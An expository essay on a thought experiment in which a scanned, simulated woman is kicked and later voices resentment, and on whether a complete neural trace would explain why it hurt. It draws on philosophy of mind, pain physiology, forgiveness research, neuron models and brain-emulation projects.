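# A simulated brain, a kick and later resentment: does explaining the mechanism explain the experience?

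## What is the thought experiment, and what does it ask?

In the simulated-brain thought experiment, scientists scan a person's brain, run a simulation of it on a computer, and follow every causal step from a painful kick to an expression of resentment a day later. The question is whether someone who had followed all those steps would know why the kick hurt. The case is part of an old debate in the philosophy of mind about whether explaining how a brain works would also explain what it is like to have one.

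Experience, which philosophers also call phenomenal consciousness, is usually described as "what it is like" for the person who has it. When someone is kicked in the shin, the unpleasant throb they feel is an experience. A report is the sentence "it hurt", or the silent judgement that it hurt, treated as behaviour with causes. The spoken sentence, for example, is produced by muscles that moved because nerves fired. People mostly report pain because they are in pain, so in ordinary life nobody needs to separate the experience from the report, but this thought experiment depends on the distinction.

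Pain also has a functional role, which consists of its typical causes and effects. Knocks and burns cause pain, and pain causes wincing, limping, complaint and wariness of whatever did the damage. Philosophers disagree about whether there is more to pain than this role.

David Chalmers (1995), in *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness*, separated the "easy problems" of consciousness from the "hard problem". The easy problems concern what the mind does, such as how a person tells a kick from a nudge, remembers it, and talks about it. To explain how the brain does such things, researchers "postulate a mechanism", in the words of Scientific American's *Why the Mystery of Consciousness Is Deeper Than We Thought*. The hard problem is why experience accompanies any of this processing, so that the kick hurts as well as causing a wince. The easy problems are easy only by comparison. According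 to the National Humanities Center's *Doing, Feeling, Meaning and Explaining* (2011), which contrasts explaining doing with explaining feeling, cognitive science cannot yet explain how people do what they do, but there is no reason to expect that it never will. The thought experiment assumes that cognitive science has already explained this for one person and one kick.

### Ana and the kick

In the thought experiment, a team scans the brain of a woman named Ana and loads the scan into a computer, which also simulates a body for her and a room. In that room, a man she has been arguing with deliberately kicks her hard on the shin. The simulated Ana winces and pulls her leg back. She goes home and sleeps, and she keeps a memory of the kick. The next day a friend asks how she is, and she says, "It hurt, and I still resent him." The team has logged everything and uses the log to assemble the trace,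 a complete record and explanation of the causal steps from the kick to those words.

In September 2024 the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight described a similar case in *Consciousness will slip through our fingers*. Dynomight imagined scanning the reader's brain, simulating the physics of every neuron, connecting the simulation to a robot body and asking the robot how it feels. The robot answers that it is totally conscious and would like to stay switched on.

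Ana's case needs four stipulations, and each of them removes a cheap way out.

The scan captures everything relevant to what Ana does and says. Defining relevance by what she feels would settle the question in advance. If the scan were incomplete, a reader could blame any mystery on missing data, for example by supposing that the team recorded the electrical activity but ignored chemistry that pain depends on. Nobody knows how fine the scan would have to be. Dynomight lists candidates that range from average firing rates in columns of cortex to the voltages and chemical concentrations along the branches of each neuron. The thought experiment assumes whichever level is enough, and a simulation at that level is a strong simulation. Laboratories are a long way from achieving this. *Does brain activity cause consciousness?* (Gidon, Aru and Larkum, 2022) describes recording every action potential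 (the electrical pulse by which a neuron signals) in every neuron of a brain as a goal that new tools are bringing closer.

The simulation follows only known physical laws. If a soul or some undiscovered force acted on the biological Ana's neurons, the simulation would lack it and would soon stop behaving like her. The thought experiment therefore assumes that nothing of the kind acts on her brain, though Dynomight jokingly concedes that science might yet find immortal souls in the pineal gland. Someone who rejects this assumption about the world is rejecting the set-up.

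Investigators can inspect every step of the simulation, pausing it to zoom in on any part and work out what that part contributes. The thought experiment assumes they have enough time and intelligence to understand what they find. No actual person could read the whole log, but the question is what the log would explain to someone who understood it.

It more or less follows from the scan and the physics that the simulated Ana says what the original would have said in the same situation. Dynomight argues, in the case of the robot, that you would say you were conscious because of the physics in your brain, and that the same physics drives the robot. A sceptic therefore cannot expect Ana to give a flat or puzzled answer that would show she is a simulation.

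### Two questions that are easy to run together

Question (a) is whether the simulated Ana feels anything, and question (b) is whether the trace explains experience. Most people who hear the case start arguing about (a), by asking whether a computer could be in pain.

*Consciousness of simulations and uploads*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, deals only with (a). Its subject, Simone, exists as an atom-by-atom simulation. If asked whether she still feels conscious, as she did in her biological body, she will almost certainly say yes, and the writer is at first inclined to believe her. The writer then imagines doing the same calculation by hand, with a huge supply of pencils and paper. Simone gives the same answer, but now the writer does not believe her, because pencil marks do not seem like something that could add up to a feeling. In a later note on the post, the writer admits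 that this may have been an argument from incredulity.

Suppose instead that a scanner records Ana's living brain while a real man kicks her shin, and the team compiles a trace from that recording. It explains her wince, her memory and her words just as the other trace did. Nobody doubts that this Ana felt the kick, so question (a) does not arise. But someone reading the trace sees nerves fire, a leg withdraw and a sentence come out, and can still ask why any of it hurt. Dynomight makes the same point with an imagined device that measures everything in a living brain. Its user could in principle explain everything the brain's owner does, but would face the same difficulty as with a simulation.

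Anyone who is certain that computers cannot feel still has to answer (b), and in fact has more to explain. If the simulated Ana feels nothing, then two systems produce the same sentence through matching causal steps, and only one of them is in pain. Something about living tissue must make the difference, and we could not identify it from a list of the steps they share. Someone might equally be confident that the simulated Ana is in pain, because she is so like the original, and have no idea why either of them is. Whether simulations feel is a separate dispute. For (b), the computer is useful mainly because it makes the trace complete and readable.

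### Why the case includes resentment

If the thought experiment ended at the wince, few people would complain that an account of the mechanism had left something out. Pulling a leg away from a blow is close to a reflex, and many simple machines also back away from contact.

Ana's shin may have stopped aching by the next day, so what she says then depends on memory. The trace has to show how the kick leaves a lasting change and how that change shapes her speech many hours later. Resentment also requires a judgement that someone did wrong. If Ana had learned that the man slipped, the kick would have hurt as much but her resentment would probably have faded, so the trace must also include how she interprets his intentions and what she thinks people owe one another. Her words "It hurt" are about her own experience. They matter most for (b), because people rely on such claims when they credit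 each other with pain, and the trace now contains the causes of this one. Resentment presumably has a feel of its own too, so the same question comes up again on the second day.

Memory alone would supply some of this. Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz, in *Monadology*, a short treatise he began in 1714, observed that dogs who see a stick remember the pain it caused them, howl and run away. This is a delayed response to pain, but in his account the dogs hold no view about whether they deserved the beating and do not describe what it was like.

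### Leibniz's mill

The same treatise contains a precursor of the whole thought experiment. In section 17, Leibniz supposes a machine built so that it can think, feel and perceive. He imagines it enlarged, with the same proportions, until a person could walk into it as into a mill. The visitor would find only "parts that work upon one another", and nothing to explain a perception. Because the proportions are unchanged, the large machine works just as the small one did, so the visitor cannot blame the failure on the size of the parts. Leibniz concludes that perception belongs to a simple substance, one without parts, and not to a machine.

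A letter of 1702 to the philosopher Pierre Bayle comes even closer to Ana's case. Stewart Duncan, in *Leibniz's Mill Arguments Against Materialism*, quotes its longest version, which may be a draft that Leibniz cut down before sending. Leibniz imagines having "eyes as penetrating as you like", able to see the smallest parts of bodies, and says that this would not help him. He allows that a machine might produce the most wonderful things in the world, but says nobody could understand how it might perceive them.

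On Duncan's reading, Leibniz argues in section 17 that sizes, shapes and motions do not combine to make something that thinks, because we cannot conceive how they could. Paul Lodge, in *Leibniz's Mill Argument Against Mechanical Materialism Revisited*, still leans towards a reading he and Marc Bobro had proposed earlier, which relies on Leibniz's definition of perception three sections before the mill. Leibniz defines perception there as a state that represents a multitude in a unity. On this reading, a machine always has parts, so it is never a unity in the strict sense, and no description of its workings could capture perception.

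The choice between these readings matters a good deal for Ana's case. The argument from unity needs Leibniz's doctrine of partless substances, which a materialist has no reason to grant, and it doesn't concern hurting in particular. The argument from inconceivability applies directly to Ana, but it is still weak. Lodge cites Leibniz's own warning, from another reply to Bayle in 1702, that failing to conceive something proves nothing until one shows where it conflicts with reason. What Leibniz found missing from the mill was also broader than experience, because he counted many states that nobody is aware of as perceptions.

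Lodge remarks that the mill adds no premise and only makes vivid what mechanical explanation has to work with. The simulation does somewhat more, because the trace shows investigators what each part of Ana's brain contributes to the wince, the memory and the sentence. Leibniz's visitor only looks around, so a materialist can say that the visitor saw the explanation and failed to recognise it, just as someone who had never heard of flour could walk through a real mill and miss what it was for. The simulated Ana also talks about her pain, whereas Leibniz did not have his visitor ask the machine anything.

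### Broad's archangel

Two centuries later, in *The Mind and Its Place in Nature* (1925), the Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad replaced the visitor with a "mathematical archangel" who can do any calculation and sees the structure of atoms as easily as we see haystacks. Broad was comparing two views of how a whole relates to its parts, and he imagined the archangel so that human limits would not affect the comparison. On the mechanistic view, anyone who knows the parts, their arrangement and the general laws can deduce how the whole will behave, as a person who had never seen a clock could predict its movements from its construction. On the emergent view, some properties of wholes obey laws that people can learn only by studying samples of those wholes.

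If the mechanistic view is right about chemistry, Broad's archangel can work out the structure of ammonia without ever encountering a sample, and can deduce that it is a gas and dissolves readily in water. He can also predict the changes it would cause in the lining of the nose, the olfactory nerves and so on. But he could not know that a smell would accompany those changes, or that it would be the peculiar smell of ammonia, unless someone told him or he had smelled it himself.

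Broad supports this by contrasting motion with colour. We can describe a motion that nobody has witnessed by giving it a direction and a velocity, but we cannot arrive at sky-blue that way from the general idea of colour; we have to have seen it. So even if we knew that vibrations go with colours, we could not work out which vibration goes with which shade. Broad infers that we have to learn the laws connecting microscopic events with colours and smells from instances. He concedes that when we cannot deduce purely physical behaviour such as breathing, the fault may lie in our knowledge or our mathematics, but he thinks this cannot explain why we fail to deduce smells.

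The argument is more convincing about the particular smell than about whether there is any smell at all. It also depends on which concepts the archangel has, so one could reply that the limit is in his concepts and not in the chemistry.

Ana's case carries the calculation further than Broad did. His archangel stops somewhere around the olfactory nerves. If he continued to the brain and then the mouth, he would predict that people who sniff ammonia say that it stinks. Broad makes an exception for an archangel whom somebody has told about the smell, but this archangel can calculate what people would tell him. Similarly, someone with Ana's trace can predict each word of "It hurt, and I still resent him." The trace therefore explains why she says that, even if it leaves something else unexplained.

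## What happens between the kick and the resentment?

Nobody can yet write out Ana's trace in full. Neuroscientists best understand the first second of it, because they can record from single nerve fibres like those in her leg. For the resentment a day later, they have mostly brain scans of small groups of volunteers, so they can describe that part only roughly.

### From the shin to the spinal cord

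The man's shoe dents the skin over Ana's shin and squeezes the tissue underneath. Nociceptors, the nerve cells that respond to damage or the threat of it, turn that pressure into electrical signals. *Neuroanatomy of spinal nociception and pain in dogs and cats*, a veterinary review, cites findings in humans and mice that specialised supporting cells form a mesh around nociceptor endings in the skin, although textbooks usually describe the endings as bare. A shin has little padding, so the kick probably also sets off nociceptors in the periosteum, the membrane that covers bone. *The Physiology of Bone Pain. How Much Do We Really Know?* reports that the fibres serving this membrane in cats' jaws conduct at speeds typical of pain fibres elsewhere.

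A fibre's speed depends partly on whether it has a sheath of myelin, a fatty insulation. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Somatotopic Representation of Second Pain in the Primary Somatosensory Cortex*, give about 15 metres per second for Aδ fibres, which have a thin sheath, and about 1 metre per second for C fibres, which have none. If the path from Ana's shin to her spinal cord is about a metre long, a signal takes about 67 milliseconds in an Aδ fibre and about a second in a C fibre. This is why a knock often produces a sharp pain and then, after a noticeable pause, a duller or burning one. Estimates of the Aδ speed vary, and *Omega-Conotoxins as Experimental Tools and Therapeutics in Pain Management* gives a range of 12 to 36 metres per second, which would put the arrival between 28 and 83 milliseconds.

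Jin and colleagues detected both signals in the brain. They aimed brief laser pulses at the feet of 95 people and recorded electrical activity from the scalp. The laser excites Aδ and C fibres by heating the skin, without pressing on it. The earliest responses came after 180 to 200 milliseconds for the Aδ signal and about 1,100 for the C signal. The gap of roughly 920 milliseconds is close to the 933 expected from the one-metre calculation if the later stages take about as long for both signals.

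A kick does press on the skin, though, and for pressure the textbook speeds need a correction. Bouchatta, Thorell and colleagues (2026), in *Coding of mechanical pain by myelinated and unmyelinated nociceptors*, recorded from single fibres in a nerve of the arm. Some of them did not respond to a soft brush, fired faster the harder a probe pressed, and conducted at about 48.5 metres per second, as fast as fibres for touch. When the team passed a tiny current through one of these fibres, the participant felt a "sharp-stinging" pain at the spot on the skin that the fibre served. The samples are small, since the speed comes from three fast fibres and the matching figure of 0.8 metres per second from two C fibres. If the nerves of the leg are similar, the delays over one metre look like this:

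| Fibre | Speed | Time to cover one metre |
|---|---|---|
| Fast fibre for painful pressure | 48.5 m/s | 21 ms |
| Aδ fibre, textbook figure | 15 m/s | 67 ms |
| C fibre, textbook figure | 1 m/s | 1,000 ms |
| C fibre for painful pressure | 0.8 m/s | 1,250 ms |

All these fibres end in the dorsal horn, towards the back of the spinal cord. There they excite both neurons that send signals to the brain and local circuits that control the leg muscles. In *Central role for fast nociceptors in mechanical nocifensive behavior and sensitization*, Chen, Thorell and colleagues (2026) bred mice whose fast pain fibres they could switch on with light. Switching on the fibres made the mice pull their paws away quickly and precisely, avoid the place where it happened, and change their facial expressions in ways that suggest pain. Inhibiting the fibres strongly impaired withdrawal from painful pressure.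 The team also tested a person who lacks the thickest myelinated fibres, and healthy volunteers with a nerve block that mainly affected those fibres. They showed no withdrawal reflex to painful pressure and felt less pain from it.

Ana's leg is therefore probably moving before any signal from her slow fibres arrives. A tenth of a second after the kick, a signal moving at 0.8 metres per second has travelled only eight centimetres.

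### Where it hurts and how much

Neurons from the spinal cord carry the signals to the thalamus, deep in the brain, which passes them on to several areas of the cortex. One of these areas, the primary somatosensory cortex, contains a map of the body. From scalp recordings, Jin and colleagues estimated that the earliest response to a laser on the foot came from the foot area of this map, for both fast and slow fibres. In Ana's trace, activity in the leg area would explain why she reaches for her shin and not her elbow.

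Later waves came from the insula and neighbouring cortex, and from the anterior cingulate cortex. Neuroscientists often associate the insula and anterior cingulate with how unpleasant a pain is. But other sudden, attention-grabbing events produce similar waves, so these waves are not specific to unpleasantness. The size of a brain wave also did not always match the pain people reported. When the laser hit the hand, the earliest wave triggered by the fast fibres grew steadily with participants' ratings, while the earliest wave triggered by the slow fibres was largest for moderate pain.

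The location and unpleasantness of a pain are at least partly separate, since people with a rare condition called pain asymbolia recognise a pain but do not mind it. Bouchatta and colleagues write that researchers still do not fully understand how the brain produces and combines these aspects of pain.

### What resentment is made of

Ana also sees who kicked her. She remembers the argument and saw him take aim, so she concludes that he meant it. Psychologists call inferring other people's thoughts and intentions mentalizing. Brain scans link it to several regions, including the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, which lies behind the upper middle of the forehead. Nobody can say which neurons there would have had to fire differently for Ana to conclude that he had slipped.

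The resentment that follows from this judgement has at least three parts. Ana remembers a harm, believes the man is to blame for it, and is inclined to avoid or punish him. Without the memory, she might still be cold towards him but could not say why. If she remembered the harm and blamed him but had no inclination to do either, we would probably say she had forgiven him or stopped caring. Each part has causes and effects, so we can trace all three.

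Experimenters usually study the disposition to punish by giving people a chance to punish someone. In *The strength of a remorseful heart*, participants who had been deliberately hurt by an opponent chose milder punishments if the opponent apologised. A review, *The Neural Systems of Forgiveness*, describes a study in which volunteers in a scanner divided money with people who had earlier made them fair or unfair offers. Giving little to an unfair partner was accompanied by activity in the striatum, a region that responds to rewards, but giving generously was not. Getting even may be rewarding, but activity in the striatum is only indirect evidence of that.

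Beliefs about the offender matter too. In *How the brain heals emotional wounds*, volunteers in a brain scanner imagined that someone had wronged them. The experimenters then asked them either to dwell on resentment and revenge or to forgive, and gave them a reason to forgive, such as an account of the offender's motives. Volunteers who were better at forgiving reported more relief. The offences were imaginary, so this is weaker evidence about someone like Ana, who has a bruise.

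### Overnight

By the time Ana goes to bed, the nociceptors in her shin may have stopped firing. The lasting change is in her brain, mainly in the strength of synapses, the connections between neurons. New memories take time to stabilize, a process psychologists call consolidation. What a person learns in the meantime can alter them, so an apology might alter Ana's memory of the kick.

In *Forgiveness Updates Interpersonal Memories to Be Less Negative*, Wu, Broom and colleagues (2026) tested this over two days. They told participants that two strangers had chosen pictures for them to look at in a brain scanner. Most of the pictures were nasty. Participants rated 90 of them on a scale from 1 (negative) to 4 (neutral), then learned why the strangers had chosen them. One stranger had had a hard day, had taken it out on whoever would see the pictures, and was very sorry. The other was nonchalant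 and had gone with gut feeling. Participants then saw the nasty pictures again, with instructions to forgive the stranger who had apologised and just to look at the other's pictures. The next day they rated all the pictures again.

By the second day the ratings were less negative for both strangers, presumably in part because people had got used to the pictures. The ratings improved more for the stranger who had apologised. The two sets of ratings had differed slightly before the apology, and once the team allowed for this, the extra improvement was only just statistically significant (p = .041).

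The scans showed no region that was more active overall because of the apology and the forgiving. But for pictures that had become less upsetting since the moment of forgiveness, the pattern of activity on the second day more closely resembled the pattern at that moment. Wu and colleagues found this in the right dorsomedial prefrontal cortex and in the back of the left hippocampus, a structure people need to remember events, but not in the amygdala, which responds strongly to unpleasant and threatening things. They infer that forgiving works at least partly by adding an understanding of the offender to the memory of the offence.

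This is weak evidence for what would happen in Ana's brain. The main analysis covered only 23 people because the team left out 14 who doubted that the strangers were real. The prefrontal result weakened when those 14 were included. The apology always came with an instruction to forgive, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. Seeing unpleasant pictures is also a much smaller injury than a kick.

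Researchers also disagree about whether forgiving affects memory for the facts. Dolan (2025), in *Scientists shed light on how forgiveness does and doesn’t reshape memories*, reports on a study that found people who had forgiven an offence remembered its details as clearly as others did, but with less emotion. In *Forgive and Forget*, people who forgave emotionally forgot more of the traits relevant to the offence, though their overall memory was no worse.

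In Ana's case nobody apologises, but the trace still has to cover her whole evening, because a phone call from the man or an hour of brooding could change what she says to her friend the next day.

### From the question to the sentence

The friend's question prompts Ana to recall the kick. When a person remembers an event, part of the brain activity from the original event reappears. Wu and colleagues relied on this finding when they compared patterns across the two days. Scanners record such patterns only coarsely. In their study, each measured point was a cube 2.5 millimetres on a side. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes a sample of human cortex with roughly 16,000 neurons per cubic millimetre. At that density, each cube holds about 250,000 neurons.

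Other parts of the cortex then select words, plan the sentence and control the muscles of the chest, larynx and tongue. The muscles and the nerves that drive them are well known, but nobody can follow a particular memory, neuron by neuron, until it becomes a particular sentence. This part of the trace matters most for explaining why Ana says "It hurt".

### How a simulation carries the kick forward

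A simulation can run without anyone knowing in advance how a memory becomes a sentence. It needs the state of every neuron and synapse at one moment and a rule for computing the state at the next. One of the simplest rules in common use is the leaky integrate-and-fire model:

$$\tau \frac{dV}{dt} = -(V - V_{rest}) + R\,I$$

Here V is the voltage across the neuron's membrane, V_rest is the voltage to which it returns when nothing disturbs it, I is the current arriving from other neurons, and R is the resistance of the membrane. The time constant τ (tau) sets how quickly charge leaks away. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron fires a spike and the model resets V. A computer applies the rule in small time steps of length Δt:

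$$V(t+\Delta t) = V(t) + \frac{\Delta t}{\tau}\left[-(V(t) - V_{rest}) + R\,I(t)\right]$$

Suppose the resting voltage is −70 millivolts, the threshold is −55, τ is 20 milliseconds, and a steady current makes R times I equal to 20 millivolts. With a step of 0.1 milliseconds, the first update raises the voltage by 0.1 millivolts. Later updates add less, because more charge leaks away as the voltage climbs, and the neuron fires after 277 steps, or about 28 milliseconds.

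In Ana's simulation, the kick starts as a current in her nociceptors. The simulation represents the delays along her nerves as numbers of time steps. Over one metre, a signal travelling at 15 metres per second arrives after 667 steps, and a signal travelling at 1 metre per second arrives after 10,000.

Voltages alone could not preserve a memory of the kick until the next day. With these numbers, a disturbance in a neuron's voltage shrinks to about a third of its size every 20 milliseconds and is unmeasurable after a second. Groups of neurons can keep one another firing for longer, but a lasting memory needs changes in the synapses. The model therefore gives every synapse a weight, which determines how much current an incoming spike delivers, and a plasticity rule that adjusts the weight according to recent activity. Under one well-known rule, spike-timing-dependent plasticity, a synapse becomes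 stronger if the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one and weaker if it fires just after. The simulation stores the new weights and uses them in every later step, so the friend's question triggers activity that passes through synapses altered by the kick.

At 0.1 milliseconds a step, simulating the 24 hours after the kick takes 864 million steps. A human brain has roughly 86 billion neurons, so this requires about 7 × 10¹⁹ neuron updates, not counting the synapses.

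This rule is probably too simple for a strong simulation. The Hodgkin-Huxley model, for example, also tracks the channels that let ions through a neuron's membrane. Zanichelli and colleagues note that most current models leave out neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine and serotonin that change how neurons respond to their inputs. That omission could be serious in a simulation of someone who has just been in a fight.

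### How close anyone is to scanning Ana

Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish a simulation, which only has to match a brain's outputs, from an emulation, which produces those outputs through the same internal causes. A strong simulation is an emulation by this definition. A language model trained on Ana's diary might also write that she resents the man, but if her friend asked it about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably make up an answer.

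Research has come furthest in small animals. Philip Shiu, one of Zanichelli's co-authors, and his colleagues built a model of the fruit fly's brain from a nearly complete wiring map. The model has more than 127,400 neurons and 50 million synapses, and it uses the leaky integrate-and-fire rule. The team adjusted only one free parameter, the overall strength of the synapses, and 91% of the model's 164 predictions about feeding and grooming matched experiments. However, the model's neurons are silent until something excites them, unlike real ones, and it treats dopamine and serotonin neurons as simply excitatory.

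Much larger simulations exist, but none copies an individual brain. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic* describes a model of the mouse cortex with nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses, which ran on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku in 2025. In *Scientists Preparing to Simulate Human Brain on Supercomputer*, Tangermann reports that researchers at Jülich in Germany have run a network as large as the human cortex, with 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections. He quotes Thomas Nowotny of the University of Sussex, who agrees that simulations can reach the size of a brain but says "we can't make simulations of the brain."

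The main obstacle is measurement. The largest piece of human brain mapped down to its synapses is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of the whole, and researchers have fully checked only 104 of its neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that images of an entire human brain at this resolution would take up at least two billion terabytes. Making such a map also means preserving the brain after death and cutting it into thin slices, whereas recording its activity requires a living brain. No one has yet recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once with single-cell resolution. Ana's scan would have to supply both the map and the recording for the same person.

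A review led by Ruohan Zhang of the University of Warwick also treats measurement as the limit, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem*. Zhang and colleagues expect copies of human brains to combine detailed maps of small regions with statistical estimates and MRI scans, so Ana's copy would be partly guesswork. Stanford researchers nevertheless plan to train a digital twin of the human brain on five years of new data, though questions remain about whether the project is feasible or useful, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, an essay by someone who spent a year studying the subject, estimates that the first human brain simulated on a computer is a few decades away.

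Even with a complete map of the brain, tracing the path from the kick to the resentment would take much more work. Biologists have had the full wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans* for decades, but as Nautilus' *Neuroscience’s Existential Crisis* (2021) points out, they are still working out how its 300 or so neurons produce its behaviour.

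## Does reproducing the behaviour already explain it?

A team that has built the simulated Ana could reproduce her behaviour and keep a complete log of her brain activity without explaining her resentment. When a friend asks how she is, she might say, "It hurt, and I still resent him." The log might record every neuron's voltage and every synapse's strength at every step. To explain the resentment, the team would still have to work out which of those events mattered and what they contributed.

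At four bytes each, one day's voltages alone would take up roughly 300 million terabytes. Suppose the investigators read the log up to the minute before the friend's question, calculate the rest, and predict Ana's answer word for word. If somebody asks why she resents the man, they can reply that a particular neuron fired because its inputs pushed it past −55 millivolts, and give an equally good answer for each of the other 86 billion. But they cannot say whether she would have resented him if he had slipped, or whether the argument before the kick upset her more than the kick did.

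Neuroscientists already face a small version of this problem. Grigori Guitchounts, who wrote the Nautilus essay on brain mapping, recorded 13 trillion numbers from rats' brains. He described his findings in fewer than two dozen pages by leaving out everything that did not bear on his questions. Jeff Lichtman, who maps brain wiring at Harvard, told him that nobody will suddenly understand the brain, just as nobody suddenly understands New York City, and that describing the brain may be a better goal. Guitchounts was uneasy about this because a useful description also leaves things out, and choosing what to leave out takes some understanding.

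### What counts as a mechanistic explanation

In *Thinking about Mechanisms*, Machamer, Darden and Craver (2000) define a mechanism as entities and activities organised so that they regularly produce a change from some starting condition to some end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* lists this as one of the three definitions philosophers cite most. At a synapse, for instance, one neuron releases a chemical that drifts across a gap, binds to receptors on the next neuron and changes its voltage. On their account, explaining the change means describing the mechanism, and a complete description has no missing steps.

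Machamer and colleagues call a description with missing steps a sketch. Their example is a diagram of how cells make proteins, which the biochemist Paul Zamecnik drew in 1953. It included a source of energy and the place where proteins are made, but nothing that could put the amino acids in the right order. Neuroscientists can currently offer only a sketch of Ana's resentment too, because they cannot fill in the steps from a memory to a sentence.

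The log would fill in all of those steps. However, Machamer and colleagues also want an explanation to connect several levels. They argue that nobody properly understands a sodium channel without knowing what it contributes to a nerve impulse and to signals between neurons. Their definition gives little guidance on how much detail to include, and Franklin-Hall (2016) argues in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints* that such accounts need further restrictions.

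An explanation can also make sense and be wrong. In 1954 James Watson proposed that amino acids drop into holes of different shapes in RNA, which would have put them in order, but later evidence ruled this out. So the investigators need to test their story about Ana as well as find it satisfying. Craver later proposed a test based on interventions, in which a part belongs to the mechanism for a behaviour if changing the part changes the behaviour and setting off the behaviour changes what the part does.

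*Causal reductionism and causal structures* (Grasso et al., 2021) shows why recordings cannot replace this test. In its example, neuron A drives neurons B and B′, and B drives neuron C. B and B′ fire together, so recordings of B′ predict C without error. But forcing B′ to fire makes C no more likely to fire. Ana's log will include many neurons like B′, which fire whenever she is resentful but don't cause her resentment.

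### Removing the resentment and leaving the wince

In a living brain, experimenters can make only a few such changes. In a simulation, as *The embodied brain* (2026) points out for models of animals, they can alter any part of the nervous system or the body. The team can therefore restart Ana from the moment before the kick, change one thing and see what she does. Nobody has run this experiment, but from what is known about the stages involved, the results would probably look like this:

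| Change to the simulation | The wince | "It hurt" | "I still resent him" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The man trips and kicks her by accident | Stays | Stays | Mostly goes |
| No synapse changes strength until the next day | Stays | Goes | Goes, at least over the kick |
| The muscles of her face and leg stop responding for two seconds | Goes | Stays | Stays |
| The pain fibres in her leg stop firing | Mostly goes | Goes | Probably stays, since he still aimed a kick at her |

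Making the man trip removes the resentment and leaves the wince. The team could get the same result inside Ana's brain by altering the activity that carries her belief about his intentions. Switching off the muscles removes the wince and leaves the resentment, although the next day she might also complain that she had been unable to move. Freezing the synapses is crude, because she would also forget the rest of the day. Resetting only the synapses that store the memory of the kick would be better, but to pick them out the team would already have to know how her brain stores it.

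The team can check Ana's explanation in the same way. *Mind Causality* warns that people sometimes make up reasons for what they do, so an account of the brain's computations can be more accurate than their own. If the team deletes the kick and Ana is just as resentful the next day, it's likely that the earlier argument caused her resentment and she was wrong to blame the kick.

### One event at three levels

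The neuroscientist David Marr, with Tomaso Poggio, proposed that we can understand a system at three levels (summarised in Jonas and Kording, 2017, *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*). The computational level is the problem the system solves, the algorithmic level is the procedure it uses, and the physical level is the parts that carry out the procedure.

At the computational level, Ana's brain has to track who has deliberately harmed her so that she can decide how to treat them. One algorithm for this stores each incident with a judgement about the person's motives, and retrieves it when the person comes to mind. Another keeps a single score for each person, lowers it after every injury and discards the details. Either would make her wary of the man. But she could mention the kick only if her brain had stored the incident, so her answer to her friend is evidence that it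 did. At the physical level, the explanation is about synapses, ion channels and the timing of spikes.

These accounts do not compete. If a friend asks why Ana resents the man, "because he kicked her on purpose" is a good answer, and a list of ion channels would be a strange one. But a pharmacologist who wants to know why a drug made Ana less resentful needs to know about the ion channels.

### The microprocessor

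Jonas and Kording wanted to know whether complete data would lead neuroscientists to this sort of understanding. They needed a system that people already understood, so they chose the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. Another team had photographed the chip under a microscope, worked out how its 3,510 transistors connect, and written a simulator that gives the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire. Jonas and Kording simulated ten seconds each of *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, treated the three games as three behaviours, and analysed the chip as if it were a brain.

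They first damaged the chip by forcing one transistor at a time to stay on, then checked whether it could still draw the first frame of each game. For 1,560 transistors, the damage stopped all three games; for 200, it stopped two; and for 186, only one. Each transistor helps with a general operation, such as adding two numbers, and damaging it stops the games that need that operation. A transistor whose damage stops only *Donkey Kong* is therefore not specific to *Donkey Kong*.

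The other methods had similar trouble. Some transistors switched more often when the last pixel displayed had a certain brightness, although they had no direct role in setting it. A statistical test for influence between regions correctly found that the chip's registers, which hold numbers temporarily, affect its accumulator, but in *Pitfall* it missed the influence in the other direction. Reducing the activity of all the transistors to six patterns revealed the chip's clock and the signal for reading and writing memory. Together, these results still did not show what electrical engineering students learn, which is that the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it, carries it out on the contents of its registers and then fetches the next one.

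*The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* made the point earlier with an invented story. A neuropsychologist collects a hundred computers that someone has hit with a hammer and finds that the ones with no picture all have damaged video cards, but is still far from knowing how a computer works.

Jonas and Kording list many differences between a chip and a brain. They also used the methods naively and had no way to make the chip perform one operation at a time, which would have made the damage easier to interpret. They conclude only that neuroscientists would not understand the chip with current approaches. Brains may be even harder to understand. Engineers know what the chip's modules are, but nobody knows whether a brain divides into modules in a similar hierarchy, as the Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* points out.

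The study shows that a complete log and the freedom to break any part are not enough to produce an explanation. The changes to Ana's simulation are more promising because someone chose them to test higher-level explanations. For example, making the man trip tests whether his apparent intention matters. Forcing her neurons on one at a time would mostly produce a long list of neurons she cannot speak without.

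### The roundworm

The chip could be simulated from its wiring diagram because every transistor follows the same known rule. Biologists published the wiring diagram of the roundworm *C. elegans* in the 1980s, but it was not enough to simulate the worm's nervous system. It shows which of the 302 neurons connect, but not how strongly one affects another or how each responds to its inputs. Recordings of activity help, but Zanichelli and colleagues note that observing neurons without disturbing them often leaves a model's parameters undetermined, so quite different models can fit the same data.

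A simulated worm also needs a body, since its movements change what it senses next. Szigeti, Gleeson and colleagues (2014), in *OpenWorm*, described an international project to simulate both the worm's neurons and its soft body moving in fluid. Similar models can now reproduce specific behaviours, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. The review *From small brains to smart machines* describes one that links a detailed nervous system to muscles and an environment in a closed loop, and suggests that it could replace some slow experiments on live worms. *The embodied brain* reports similar work on flies, in which Wang-Chen and colleagues gave a simulated fly a visual system modelled on the real fly's wiring and used its responses to steer the fly as it chased another simulated fly.

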